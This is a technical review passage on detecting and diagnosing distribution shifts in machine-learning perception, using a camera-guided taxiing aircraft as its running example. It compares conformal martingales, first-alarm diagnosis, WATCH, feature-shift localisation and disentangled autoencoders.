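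A deliberate test keeps one possible cause constant while changing another. Engel, Usenko and Cremers (2016), in *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry*, took 1,000 images of a static scene at 120 exposure times from 0.05 to 20 milliseconds. Because the scene didn't change, the changes in brightness had to come from the camera. An aircraft could run a small version of this test by setting a known exposure time and comparing the resulting image with a stored one of the same place. The test would fail if a faulty shutter always opened for half the requested time. Switching a taxi light on and off would reveal that fault, because the light would add half its usual brightness to the image.

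Manoeuvres can serve as tests too. *Observability Analysis of Joint Steering and Extrinsic Calibration* (Mishra, 2026) analyses a vehicle with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. There are seven unknowns: the vehicle's position and heading, the lidar's position and angle on the vehicle, and a bias in the steering. At a standstill, the measurements determine neither the lidar's angle nor the steering bias. Driving straight does not determine the lidar's position, and a steady curve leaves one combination of positions and angle undetermined, but a straight stretch together with a curve determines all seven unknowns. The result is purely mathematical, so noise would limit the accuracy in practice.

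The right manoeuvre depends on the sensors. Song, Richard and Olivares-Mendez (2025) proved in *Observability Investigation for Rotational Calibration of (Global-pose aided) VIO* that purely straight motion can leave at least one angle between a camera and an inertial sensor undetermined. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. An aircraft rolling down a runway moves in a nearly straight line, so a gentle curve might provide better evidence than another kilometre of straight travel.

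### Several causes at once, and causes missing from the list

Causes can also act together. If daylight halves and the camera doubles its exposure time to compensate, the pixel values stay the same, so neither change can be detected from them.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how changes in driving conditions combine. In a simulator built from real recordings, they varied five factors separately and together: rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They calculated how much less successful their driving networks were than in the training conditions.

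| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.15% |
| Day to night | 31.00% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.63% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.02% |

The first two drops are almost equal, so a monitor that tracked only driving success couldn't distinguish a move to the city from nightfall. Both changes together cause a smaller drop than either one alone, although adding their separate effects would give a drop of about 62%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. An engineer who knew that night had fallen and subtracted its usual 31% would have no drop left to explain, and would overlook the move to the city.

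By contrast, combining a change of season with nightfall appears to amplify the damage, but this evidence is weaker. Testing a change from spring to summer requires a network trained on spring data, and most of the networks in the study were trained on summer data, so the 81% and the 31% probably describe different networks.

Performance doesn't show how many changes occurred either. One of the simpler networks succeeded 40.88% of the time after one change, 40.66% after two and 39.20% after three.

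Some attribution methods divide a joint effect among its causes. Leest and colleagues mention Shapley values, which average what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could occur. For the city and nightfall, these are about 14.4% and 14.2%, which add up to the combined drop. But neither number predicts how much a repair would help. Based on the averages used to calculate them, if day returned and the car stayed in the city, the drop would grow from 28.63% to 31.15%.

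*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out that the number of possible shifts to consider also grows exponentially with the number of input features. It narrows them down by assuming that we know which variables affect which, and that every variable is observed. The second assumption fails for an aircraft if nothing measures its camera's mounting angle.

Assuming a limit on how many faults can occur together also narrows the candidates. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a car with a lidar-based obstacle detector, a camera-based one, and a module that merges their results. One test compares the lidar's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's with the merged ones. If both tests fail, five explanations fit: a fault in the camera-based detector alone, in any two of the three modules, or in all three. If only one module can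 be faulty, it must be the camera-based detector. In general, a monitor can identify every set of up to *κ* faults if, and only if, no two such sets can produce the same test results.

The true cause may also be missing from the monitor's list. Suppose an even film of dirt darkens the lens. It dims both headlights and tarmac, as a short exposure would, but leaves motion blur unchanged, as dusk would. A monitor that compares only dusk and short exposure, and measures only blur, will raise the probability it assigns to dusk. If it also measures the headlights' brightness, neither cause will fit all the evidence, which is a reason to suspect a third.

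Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed causes, so by itself it cannot show that the true cause is missing from the list. Antonante and colleagues allow designers to add an "unknown failure mode" to cover unlisted causes, such as the film of dirt. But someone still has to estimate how probable the evidence would be under a cause that nobody has described.

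## Can several monitors running together identify the kind of shift?

Hindy and colleagues run separate recency-prediction monitors at different stages of the taxiing aircraft's software and use the alarms to infer the kind of shift. Their image monitor compares old and new images, and their output monitor compares old and new pairs of cross-track and heading estimates. Designers can add monitors on the steering angle, or on any feature that a particular problem is likely to change. Each monitor has its own classifier and score, and the alarm threshold is still 100.

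Hindy and colleagues diagnose the shift by which monitor alarms first. If the image monitor does, they diagnose sensor degradation and replace the sensor. If the output monitor does, they diagnose a new environment and retrain the network on recent data. They rely on the order because, although they expect a degraded sensor to change only the images, both monitors eventually alarmed in the experiments, whether the sensor was degraded or the airport was new.

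### How the first-alarm rule performed

In Experiment 1, the stored images came from simulated morning taxi runs at one airport. The new runs either had steadily growing image noise or were set at a different airport, John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York. Experiment 5 used the floating robot that steers towards a docking target. The comparison method runs two conformal martingales side by side.

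| Experiment | Shift | Mean steps to alarm, recency monitors | Mean steps to alarm, conformal martingales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aircraft) | Sensor noise | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| 1 (aircraft) | New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| 5 (robot) | Sensor noise | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| 5 (robot) | New starting position | 18.20 | 58.3 |

Neither method raised a false alarm in either experiment, and both identified the right shift in all 100 trials of Experiment 1, so the recency monitors were faster there but no more accurate. The alarms came early enough to be useful, since without a repair the aircraft left the runway after about 105 runs with growing noise and about 85 at the new airport.

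The shifts were narrower than their names suggest. At the new airport, the aircraft followed the same weaving path but with wider swings, because the runway is wider. The experimenters therefore built in the change that the output monitor was supposed to detect. If the aircraft had held the centreline equally well at both airports, that monitor would have had much less change to detect. For the robot, the "environment shift" was a starting position about a metre from the old one, with the same table and target. The "sensor noise" may have been blur, because the paper's appendix gives it a 15-by-15 kernel, which is a setting for blur, and later calls it a blur.

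The robot test also has a statistical weakness. Each starting position supplied only 30 sequences of images, but the conformal martingales took an average of 58.3 steps to detect the new position. Some sequences must therefore have supplied more than one image, but the 1% guarantee depends on using only one image per run.

Experiment 4 is more informative because it gives the alarm times of all the monitors for every shift. It adds a brightness monitor and a third shift, which halves the brightness of the images.

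| Shift | Image monitor (mean runs) | Output monitor (mean runs) | Brightness monitor (mean runs) | Right monitor alarmed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 15.51 | 26.15 | No alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.72 | 16.41 | No alarm | 100% |
| Lower brightness | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 | 89% |

In the remaining 11% of brightness trials, the image monitor raised an alarm first, so the rule would have attributed the shift to the sensor. Hindy and colleagues explain that darkening also changes the distribution of images, and that sensor noise eventually changes the estimates as well as the images.

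An accuracy of 89% can still leave most diagnoses of a bad sensor wrong. Suppose that 95 of every 100 shifts in service are changes in brightness and 5 are degraded sensors. The image monitor would alarm first in all 5 sensor cases and in about 10 (11%) of the brightness cases. About 10 of the 15 resulting orders to replace a sensor would be mistaken.

The margins between monitors are also not much larger than the variation between experiments. At the new airport, the output monitor beat the image monitor by 6.3 runs. But the output monitor's average was 21.73 runs in Experiment 1 and 16.41 in Experiment 4, a difference of 5.3 runs that the paper doesn't explain.

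### Choosing a feature for brightness

Hindy and colleagues built the brightness monitor using ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. To find the layer whose output corresponds most closely to brightness, they built a martingale on every intermediate layer, ran them all on darkened images, and chose layer 49 because its martingale raised an alarm first. The monitor's classifier compares the 100,352 numbers that this layer outputs for each image.

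This procedure selects for a fast response to darkening but not for ignoring other changes. Experiment 4 may also overstate the monitor's speed, since the team apparently chose the layer using the same kind of darkening they later tested.

Layer 49 is also a surprising choice, because it is the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, and features that late in a network usually describe objects more than brightness. The monitor on this layer unexpectedly didn't react when the scene changed to another airport. A designer would have to test it at many more airports before relying on it not to react to a new one. The average pixel value would measure brightness more directly, although darker tarmac would change it too.

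### What the 1% guarantee covers

The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each monitor separately. With *K* monitors, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is at most *K*%, so the limit for three monitors is 3%. This holds even if the monitors tend to alarm together, because adding the separate probabilities never underestimates the combined probability.

Designers can restore the 1% limit by raising the threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, analyse a rule that sets the threshold to the number of monitors divided by the permitted error, which is 300 for three monitors and 1%. Fifteen right picks in a row bring the score to only about 298, so the earliest possible alarm moves from the thirteenth run to the sixteenth.

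Monitors that restart to stay sensitive to late shifts need a different calculation, because they will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing ever changes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that a report made at that alarm is entirely false, however long the average wait. They therefore set a limit on the error that grows in proportion to how long the monitoring lasts. For three monitors, at most 400 runs and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold under their rule is 3 × 400 / 0.05 = 24,000.

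None of these limits applies to the diagnosis. In this theory, an alarm is false only if the monitored quantity hasn't changed. If sensor noise changes the distribution of the network's estimates, the output monitor's alarm is true, even if it comes first and leads an engineer to wrongly diagnose a new airport. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the right monitor will reach it first.

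### Why the order of alarms can mislead

The network computes its estimates from the images, so if nobody alters the network, the distribution of estimates can change only when the distribution of images does. Whenever the output monitor correctly detects a change, an alarm from the image monitor would also be correct. If the output monitor alarms first, it does so because its classifier needed fewer runs to learn the difference.

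Which monitor alarms first depends partly on how the engineers built the two classifiers. The output classifier receives four numbers, two from each run, while the image classifier has to learn from whole pictures. A better image classifier might recognise a new airport within a run or two. The image monitor would then alarm first, and the diagnosis would change from a new airport to a bad sensor even though the shift was the same.

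The first-alarm rule has a theory, but it needs stronger assumptions. In *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*, Warner and Fellouris (2023) study a related score, the CuSum, which adds up the evidence for one particular change and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative. They assume that the designers know the distribution of the data before the change and after each possible change, that the data channels are independent, and that only one channel changes. Under these assumptions, the probability of naming the wrong channel is at most roughly *C* × *b* × e^−*b*, where *b* is the alarm threshold and *C* depends on the number of channels and the size of the change.

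For three channels whose average rises by one standard deviation, *C* is 6. The bound is about 28% if e^*b* is 100 and below 1% if e^*b* is 10,000. The real error rate may be much lower than the bound. Still, even under ideal assumptions, a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms may be too low to guarantee a reliable diagnosis.

The taxiing monitors meet none of the three assumptions. Nobody knows in advance what images from a failing camera will look like, the estimates depend on the images, and most shifts change both. Warner and Fellouris also analyse an example in which two of three channels change together. The score for the correct pair grows fastest, but the score for one of those channels alone also grows, half as fast. In general, the score for a wrong cause grows if the new data are closer to what that cause would produce than to ordinary data. Darkened images are closer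 to a degraded sensor's output than to ordinary images, which fits the image monitor's alarms in the brightness trials.

The timing of a shift also affects how reliably its cause can be identified. Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, warn that several diagnostic methods let data from before the change influence the choice of cause. These methods can misidentify the cause very often unless the change comes soon after monitoring begins. Hindy and colleagues started the sensor noise at the first step, which is the favourable case.

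A rough calculation suggests that if sensor noise began only after 100 runs, the output monitor would alarm before the image monitor in more than a quarter of deployments. In Experiment 4, the image monitor alarmed 10.6 runs before the output monitor when the shift was sensor noise. If a monitor picks correctly every time once it has learned the change, the natural logarithm of its score rises by 0.38 per run, so this lead is worth about 4 units. Before the shift, each pick that happens to be right instead of wrong is worth 1 unit. After 100 runs without a shift, two independent monitors' counts of right picks typically differ by about 7 through chance (one standard deviation), and the output monitor would need to be only about 4 ahead to alarm first.

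To remove such head starts, Warner and Fellouris reset each score at the estimated time of the change. Their method also compares the possible causes directly with one another, instead of only with ordinary data.

### What would happen with a turned camera

Hindy and colleagues didn't test a turned camera. Luo and colleagues did, but their single monitor could detect only that something had changed. The following calculation uses TaxiNet's steering rule and is not an experimental result. It assumes that the camera has turned by 2 degrees, and that the network therefore misjudges the heading by the same amount but still estimates the cross-track error correctly.

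The effect depends on what is steering. The aircraft stays on the centreline if a pilot or another navigation system is steering, but settles about 1.2 metres to one side if TaxiNet's controller is. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a different fault, in which the camera is straight but a bent steering linkage adds 0.88 degrees to every command. The numbers are average magnitudes after the aircraft has settled.

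| Monitored quantity | Turned camera, steered independently | Turned camera, steered by TaxiNet | Bent linkage, steered by TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | View rotated by 2° | View rotated by 2° and taken 1.2 m off-centre | View taken 1.2 m off-centre |
| Estimated heading error | 2° | 2° | 0° |
| Estimated cross-track error | 0 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Steering command | 0.88°, not used | 0° | 0.88° |

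When someone else steers, the images change in every run, so the image monitor should alarm. The output monitor's response depends on how much the heading varies in ordinary runs. If the heading estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, a classifier that always picks the run with the higher estimate as the newer one would be right about 92% of the time, and the monitor could alarm quickly. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the classifier would be right only about 61% of the time, just under the 62% needed for the score to grow in the long run, so the output monitor might never alarm.

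The same turned camera could therefore lead to either diagnosis. If headings normally vary a lot, the image monitor alarms first and the engineer correctly checks the camera. If they vary little, the output monitor may alarm first, and the engineer starts collecting new training data even though the airport hasn't changed.

When TaxiNet steers, the second mistake becomes more likely. The cross-track estimate has now changed along with the heading estimate, so the output classifier has more to learn from. The steering command averages zero again, so a monitor on it could detect the fault only from the correction at the start of each run. More generally, systems that compensate for errors can hide them until they can no longer compensate (Luo et al.).

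When TaxiNet steers, the turned camera and the bent linkage would set off the same two alarms if the only monitors were on the images and the outputs. Separate monitors on the heading estimate and the steering command could distinguish the two faults, because the turned camera changes only the heading estimate and the linkage changes only the command. This requires a rule that uses the whole pattern of alarms instead of only the first alarm. Even that rule would not distinguish a turned camera from a network that misjudges the heading by a constant 2 degrees at an unfamiliar airport, because both faults produce the same averages.

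### Waiting before naming a cause

The first-alarm rule might be improved, because the brightness monitor never alarmed for sensor noise or the new airport in Experiment 4. An engineer could wait for perhaps ten more runs after the first alarm, and diagnose a brightness shift if the brightness monitor had alarmed by then. This would probably have corrected most of the 11% of diagnoses that were wrong, but it would delay the diagnosis, and the engineer would have to assume there was no brightness shift if the brightness monitor hadn't alarmed.

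*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to industrial sensors such as water-level gauges. The first detector to react only starts a decision window of 40 samples. When the window ends, a fixed list of rules uses the combined evidence to choose between a real change in the process, a faulty instrument and data corrupted on the way to the software. For example, a reading that jumped faster than the pumps could have changed the water level indicates a faulty instrument. Unlike the first-alarm rule, this method can also return "undetermined" if the evidence fits no cause well enough.

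Klymenko tested the method on 2,942 simulated events. With one data channel, it correctly identified the cause of 91.2% of the events it detected, but it attributed slow sensor drift to the instrument in only 2 of 207 cases. Klymenko proves that this failure is unavoidable with one channel if the drift is slow enough to be a real change, because drift and real change then produce identical readings. Adding a second channel that measured how fast the level was really changing raised the number of correctly attributed drift cases to 198 of 213. Extra detectors on the first channel could not achieve this because they all used the same readings.

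The two monitors on the taxiing aircraft have the same limitation, since both depend on one camera. Adding a monitor on the steering angle doesn't help, because the controller computes that angle from the network's estimates.

The method also performed worse on real signals than in simulation. When Klymenko inserted similar faults into recordings from a water-circulation rig, the method detected 80.8% of them and correctly named the cause of 84.5% of those. It raised 3.6 false alarms per hour, compared with 0.22 in the simulation. The signals in both tests are single numbers with known physical limits on how fast they can change, unlike camera images.

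### Monitors for changes that nobody listed

A designer who builds one monitor per expected cause has to guess the causes beforehand. If the shift has a cause the designer didn't guess, such as fog or a dirty lens, one of the existing monitors will probably alarm first, and the rule will attribute the shift to the wrong cause. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a related trade-off in detection. A monitor on a narrow feature reacts quickly to the expected change but may miss others, while a broad monitor covers more changes but reacts more slowly. For diagnosis, narrowness is partly an advantage, since the brightness monitor can identify a brightness change only if it doesn't alarm for other shifts.

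Zhou and colleagues describe a monitor that adapts what it measures as data arrive. Before each new sample, it selects a function that should give higher values after the shift than before. It then bets on the difference between the function's value for the new sample and its average over a stored reference set. In one version, a language model generates the functions as readable concepts, so the alarm comes with a description of what changed. On three text and image datasets, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false alarm rate. The concepts worked best when the shift affected only a few readable properties. A concept such as "blurrier images" would describe the change but not its cause, which could be dirt, fog or a loose lens.

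Other recent methods use several monitors mainly to detect more kinds of change. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) builds martingales on features that target different departures from the reference data, then combines the martingales in a portfolio. A combined score can detect a change that any single component would miss, but an engineer has to check the components separately to learn which feature changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond detection by using martingales to distinguish concept shifts from extreme covariate shifts.

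*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) describes a method in which a human operator decides whether a change in the data is a failure or a harmless shift. The software first adapts its anomaly detector to the changed data in either case. It then shows the operator which features influenced the detector before and after the adaptation. The method doesn't assume that a given alarm always has the same cause, but its accuracy depends on how well the operator understands the machine.

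Such methods also need harder tests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that isolating the root cause is the most frequently reported challenge in monitoring. It recommends that researchers introduce faults, including several at once in different parts of a system, and measure how often a fault's true location appears among a monitor's top candidates. Hindy and colleagues introduced one shift at a time, and each shift had a monitor designed for it. A harder test for the taxiing aircraft would combine nightfall with a turned camera, or use a fault that none of the monitors was designed to detect.

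## How much do true labels and tests on single features add?

A monitor that receives the correct output for each image, called its label, can test whether the relation between images and labels has changed. For TaxiNet, the label is the aircraft's true cross-track and heading error when the camera took the image. If the camera has turned by 2 degrees on its mount, the images alone may look just as they would if the aircraft had turned. Comparing TaxiNet's estimates with the true headings would show that the estimates are off by about 2 degrees in the same direction on every run. If the operator has stored the images, labels that arrive weeks late delay the alarm but provide equally strong evidence.

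### Comparing only samples with the same label

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes a conformal martingale that ranks each new sample only among earlier samples with the same label. With handwritten digits, for example, it ranks a new 7 only among earlier 7s. If each digit looks the same as before, all ranks are equally likely, even if 7s become more common. The martingale's value therefore tends to grow only when some digit starts to look different.

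Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean a change in *p*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of images for a given label, and not in *p*(*y* | *x*). *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the same definition but calls it "anti-causal" concept shift. The aircraft's view from any given position gets darker at nightfall, so Vovk's test would raise an alarm, even though nightfall is usually called a covariate shift. The test would also raise an alarm for a turned camera, but not for a crosswind that only makes some positions more common.

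A second martingale uses only the labels to detect changes in how common each one is. The product of the two scores is a valid test of exchangeability, so the total evidence splits exactly into two parts. Vovk tried this on 9,298 scanned digits. An ordinary martingale reached more than 10^18, the score for changed appearance reached about 10^10, and the score for changed frequencies was higher than the ordinary martingale's. With a different measure of strangeness, there was more evidence of changed appearance and less of changed frequencies, so the two scores don't show which change was larger.

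The test needs a finite number of labels, so an engineer would have to sort the aircraft's positions into bands. But Vovk points out that any property with finitely many values can replace the label. An aircraft's monitor could use bands of sun height, which it can calculate from the time and place, and compare dusk images only with other dusk images. If the ordinary detector raises an alarm and the one using sun height doesn't, even after many runs, the sun's height probably accounts for the change. If both raise an alarm, something else has changed, such as the camera's angle. This comes close to identifying a physical cause without true positions, but only when the monitor has a measurement of that cause.

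### How WATCH adapts to mild shifts

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, monitors the size of a model's errors. For each new sample, it measures how far the prediction was from the true value, then calculates the share of stored errors that are larger. It uses this share, called a conformal p-value, to update its martingale, just as earlier conformal martingales used ranks.

An ordinary martingale counts every stored mistake equally, but WATCH weights each one by a density ratio, which is how many times more common its input has become. Suppose an airline has stored 100 labelled runs, 80 by day and 20 at dusk, and TaxiNet makes larger mistakes at dusk. In winter, half of the runs take place at dusk, so each stored dusk run gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each day run gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. On a new run, TaxiNet is off by 0.8 metres. It was off by more than that on 2 of the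 stored day runs and 8 of the stored dusk runs. The p-value is about 10% without weights and about (2 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5) / 100, or 21%, with them. The weights make the mistake look less unusual, so WATCH is less likely to raise an alarm just because it is winter.

The density ratios are unknown in practice, so WATCH estimates them with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. WATCH starts weighting only after a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, has detected a change.

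Weighting fails if the stored data contain nothing like the new inputs. For example, data from morning runs can't show how large TaxiNet's mistakes should be at night. Prinster and colleagues call this an extreme covariate shift. When a new input is so unfamiliar that the model's range of plausible outputs would have to include every possible value, WATCH lowers the p-value so that the alarm comes sooner. An alarm at nightfall may therefore mean only that the stored data provide no basis for judging TaxiNet's mistakes, even if TaxiNet still steers well.

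### What a WATCH alarm rejects

A WATCH alarm is evidence against a combination of assumptions:

- The relation *p*(*y* | *x*) hasn't changed.
- The estimated density ratios are correct.
- The stored sample is large enough to represent the model's usual mistakes accurately.

The alarm doesn't show which assumption is false. The theory also requires that a new sample not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding that the general theorem in earlier versions of the paper was wrong. Consecutive video frames violate this condition, so an aircraft would again need to use separate runs.

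To narrow down the explanation, WATCH combines the two martingales:

| Input martingale | Mistake martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

### How well WATCH worked

Prinster and colleagues measured how many samples WATCH needed to detect a concept shift in three datasets. They compared WATCH with an unweighted martingale and with a test that tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range.

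| Dataset | WATCH | Unweighted martingale | Test of predicted ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

The weights made almost no difference to speed here, and their main benefit is fewer unnecessary alarms. On small photographs with mild corruption, such as a change in brightness, the average number of unnecessary alarms fell from 34.3 to 12.2, while missed alarms rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.6. With the most severe corruption, WATCH was also faster, taking 129.7 samples instead of 170.3.

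The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. On the medical data, the team created one shift of each kind. The scores averaged over 200 repetitions followed the expected patterns, but they don't show how often an individual diagnosis would be right. The concept shift was also an easy case, because the team changed only the labels, leaving nothing for the input martingale to detect.

A turned camera also changes the images, so both martingales could raise an alarm. WATCH would then diagnose an extreme covariate shift, as it would if night fell and the images were unlike any in the stored data. It would diagnose the turned camera correctly only if the turn barely changed the overall distribution of images, which is possible if the aircraft's heading normally varies a lot.

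The diagnosis also depends on the classifier that estimates the weights. In a simulated example, the same shift caused an alarm with logistic regression, which was too simple to separate the old inputs from the new, but not with a neural network. A shift can therefore be diagnosed as "too extreme to adapt to" because the classifier is weak.

An engineer with labels can learn more by keeping the direction of each error, which WATCH's measure for numerical outputs discards. A turned camera shifts all heading estimates the same way, whereas poor light might only scatter them more widely. If the errors normally have a standard deviation of 1 degree, their average over 16 runs has a standard error of 0.25 degrees, so an offset of 2 degrees would be easy to detect.

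*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) also uses labels to describe how a model has gone wrong. Its method looks for the smallest set of features that can correct the old model's predictions on the new data. For the turned camera, subtracting a constant 2 degrees would be enough. That correction would be a useful description of the error but wouldn't show whether the camera or the network caused it.

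### Where an aircraft would get labels

Survey-grade satellite positioning can locate an antenna to within a few centimetres, and the cross-track error can then be calculated from a surveyed map of the runway. Two antennas 5 metres apart give the heading to about 0.1 degrees if the error in their relative position is 1 centimetre. These labels could be ready the same day. If the equipment is too expensive for every aircraft, an airline could fit it to a few. The airline could then discover from the labels that TaxiNet fails at dusk or at a new airport, but not that someone has knocked the camera out of position on a different aircraft.

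People could instead mark the centreline in stored images, perhaps days or weeks later. But software has to convert those marks into positions. If it uses the assumed camera angle and the camera has turned by 2 degrees, the labels will be wrong by the same 2 degrees as TaxiNet's estimates, so comparing the two won't reveal the fault. Labels can expose a sensor fault only if they don't depend on that sensor. A map has the same weakness if the aircraft uses the suspect camera to locate itself on the map.

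Even labels that arrive promptly may accumulate slowly. An aircraft that taxis four times a day would take 29 days to collect the 116 labelled samples that WATCH needed on the medical data if every run had a label, or 290 days if only one run in ten did. With a label for every run, the 16 runs in the averaging example would take four days.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) acknowledge that labelling every sample would be impractical in deployment. They train a classifier to distinguish old samples from new ones, then label only the samples it most confidently rates as new. If the deployed model performs badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, they estimated the model's accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than samples.

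### Finding the sensor that changed

Tests on single features don't need true labels. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, test whether each sensor still has its usual relation to the other sensors. They designed the test to detect attackers who replay a sensor's old readings, which leaves the sensor's own distribution unchanged.

Suppose three thermometers on an aircraft normally agree, and thermometer C starts to replay old readings.

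| Day | A (°C) | B (°C) | C (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

All three thermometers have produced the same four values, so testing each one's distribution separately finds nothing. Predicting each reading from the average of the other two reveals the fault. The predictions are wrong by an average of 5 degrees for C and 2.5 for A and B. A and B have errors because their predictions use C's readings, so the method picks the sensor with the largest discrepancy. With only A and C, the discrepancies would be equal and it would be impossible to tell which thermometer was faulty.

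Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors, one of which might be replaying old readings. When the sensors were fairly closely related, the best method identified the right sensor in 96% of attacks, while tests of each sensor's own distribution almost never did. The best method's success rate fell to 13% with the weakest relation they tried.

Natural change was a bigger problem for the method. On real household-energy data, a version that allows for gradual change found the right sensor in 96% of attacks when the samples were shuffled in time, but in only about 1% when they were in their original order. The data drift naturally, and with a threshold high enough to avoid flagging that drift, the method also missed the attacks. An aircraft's sensor readings drift in a similar way as the light and weather change.

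Testing each quantity conditioned on every other sensor can also flag the wrong one. If a camera fault darkens the images, the usual relation between brightness and sun height changes, so the test can flag both. The causal maps that Leest and colleagues propose avoid this by testing each quantity only against its direct causes. Sun height has no cause among the measured quantities, so only the camera's brightness is flagged.

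### Why a pixel is a poor unit

In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) define localisation as finding the smallest set of features whose removal makes the old and new data match. They assume that some features haven't shifted. They say that if every feature had shifted, there would be no way to tell whether the difference was natural.

When nightfall or a turned camera changes nearly every pixel, a test of each pixel's own distribution would flag almost the whole image. A test of each pixel given the others might flag very little, because neighbouring pixels change together. If every pixel becomes half as bright, for example, each one still roughly matches the average of its neighbours. Pixel tests are better suited to local faults, such as a stuck pixel or a spot of dirt on the lens.

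*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new, then flags the features most important to the classifier as possibly shifted. This works for a table of sensor readings, but if a camera has turned, the method could flag pixels all along the runway's edges without showing that a single rotation moved them.

Groups of pixels can be easier to interpret. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) locates a change from handwritten 0s to 8s mainly in the centre of the image, where an 8 has an extra stroke. The paper describes such regions as clues to where the change is, not as explanations of its cause. Handwritten digits suit the method because they fill roughly the same part of every image, whereas a runway moves around the frame as the aircraft turns.

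### Describing the change with a map or with examples

*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines an explanation as an understandable mapping that turns the old data into something close to the new data. For nightfall, the mapping might be "halve the brightness", and for the turned camera, "move the view 35 pixels to the right". Such a mapping describes a change across the whole image more usefully than a list of pixels does. But it doesn't identify the cause, since a shorter exposure could also halve the brightness and a turned aircraft could also move the view.

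The data may not determine the mapping from old samples to new ones either. Suppose the old headings are spread symmetrically around 0 degrees and the new ones are spread the same way around 2 degrees. Adding 2 to every old heading produces the new distribution, but so does subtracting every old heading from 2. The method so needs another rule, such as preferring the mapping that changes the samples least.

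Rabanser and colleagues rely on people to describe the shift. Their classifier selects the samples it most confidently classifies as new, and a person looks for what they have in common. This revealed an unexpected difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Many of the selected images were 6s, and comparing the average 6 from each set showed that the training 6s leaned slightly to the right. The difference was harmless and hard to see in single images.

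That comparison worked because it held the label fixed. An engineer with true positions could do the same for the aircraft by selecting images taken at the same heading and distance from the centreline, then averaging those from before and after the alarm separately. The runway would appear in a different place in the later average if the camera had turned, but would only look darker if night had fallen.

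### Which rung each method reaches

| Method | Needs true labels | Highest rung reached | Result for a turned camera and for nightfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-conditioned test (Vovk) | Yes | Kind of shift | Alarm for both |
| WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) | Yes | Kind of shift, if only one kind occurs | Possibly "extreme covariate shift" for both |
| Conditional feature test (Kulinski and colleagues) | No | Localisation | No useful location for either if the features are pixels |
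| Mapping from old data to new (*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*) | No | Localisation | "Moved sideways" and "darker" |
| Most shifted samples (Rabanser and colleagues) | No | Detection | A person has to recognise the difference |

None of these methods identifies the physical cause of a shift without further information or a person's judgement. Tests on single features would come closer if the features were properties such as brightness, rain and camera angle instead of pixels.

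## Can a learned image encoding name the factor that changed?

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a few dozen numbers, called latent variables, and rebuilds the image from them. If one latent variable changed only with rain and another only with brightness, a monitor could check each separately and report which factor had left its usual range. An encoding that separates factors like this is called disentangled.

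### How the encoding works

The autoencoder has two halves. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The decoder draws one value from each curve and rebuilds the image from these values. Training minimises

reconstruction error + *β* × total divergence

The divergence measures how far each curve is from the standard curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it equals (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1)/2 − ln *σ*. A latent variable that carries no information about the image can stay at *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, where the divergence is zero. With *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.5, the divergence is about 2.3, so training produces these values only if they improve the reconstruction enough.

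The original autoencoder has *β* = 1. A larger *β* penalizes information in the latent variables more heavily, so fewer of them carry any, and in favourable cases each one that does follows a single factor. If *β* is too large, the encoding becomes uninformative.

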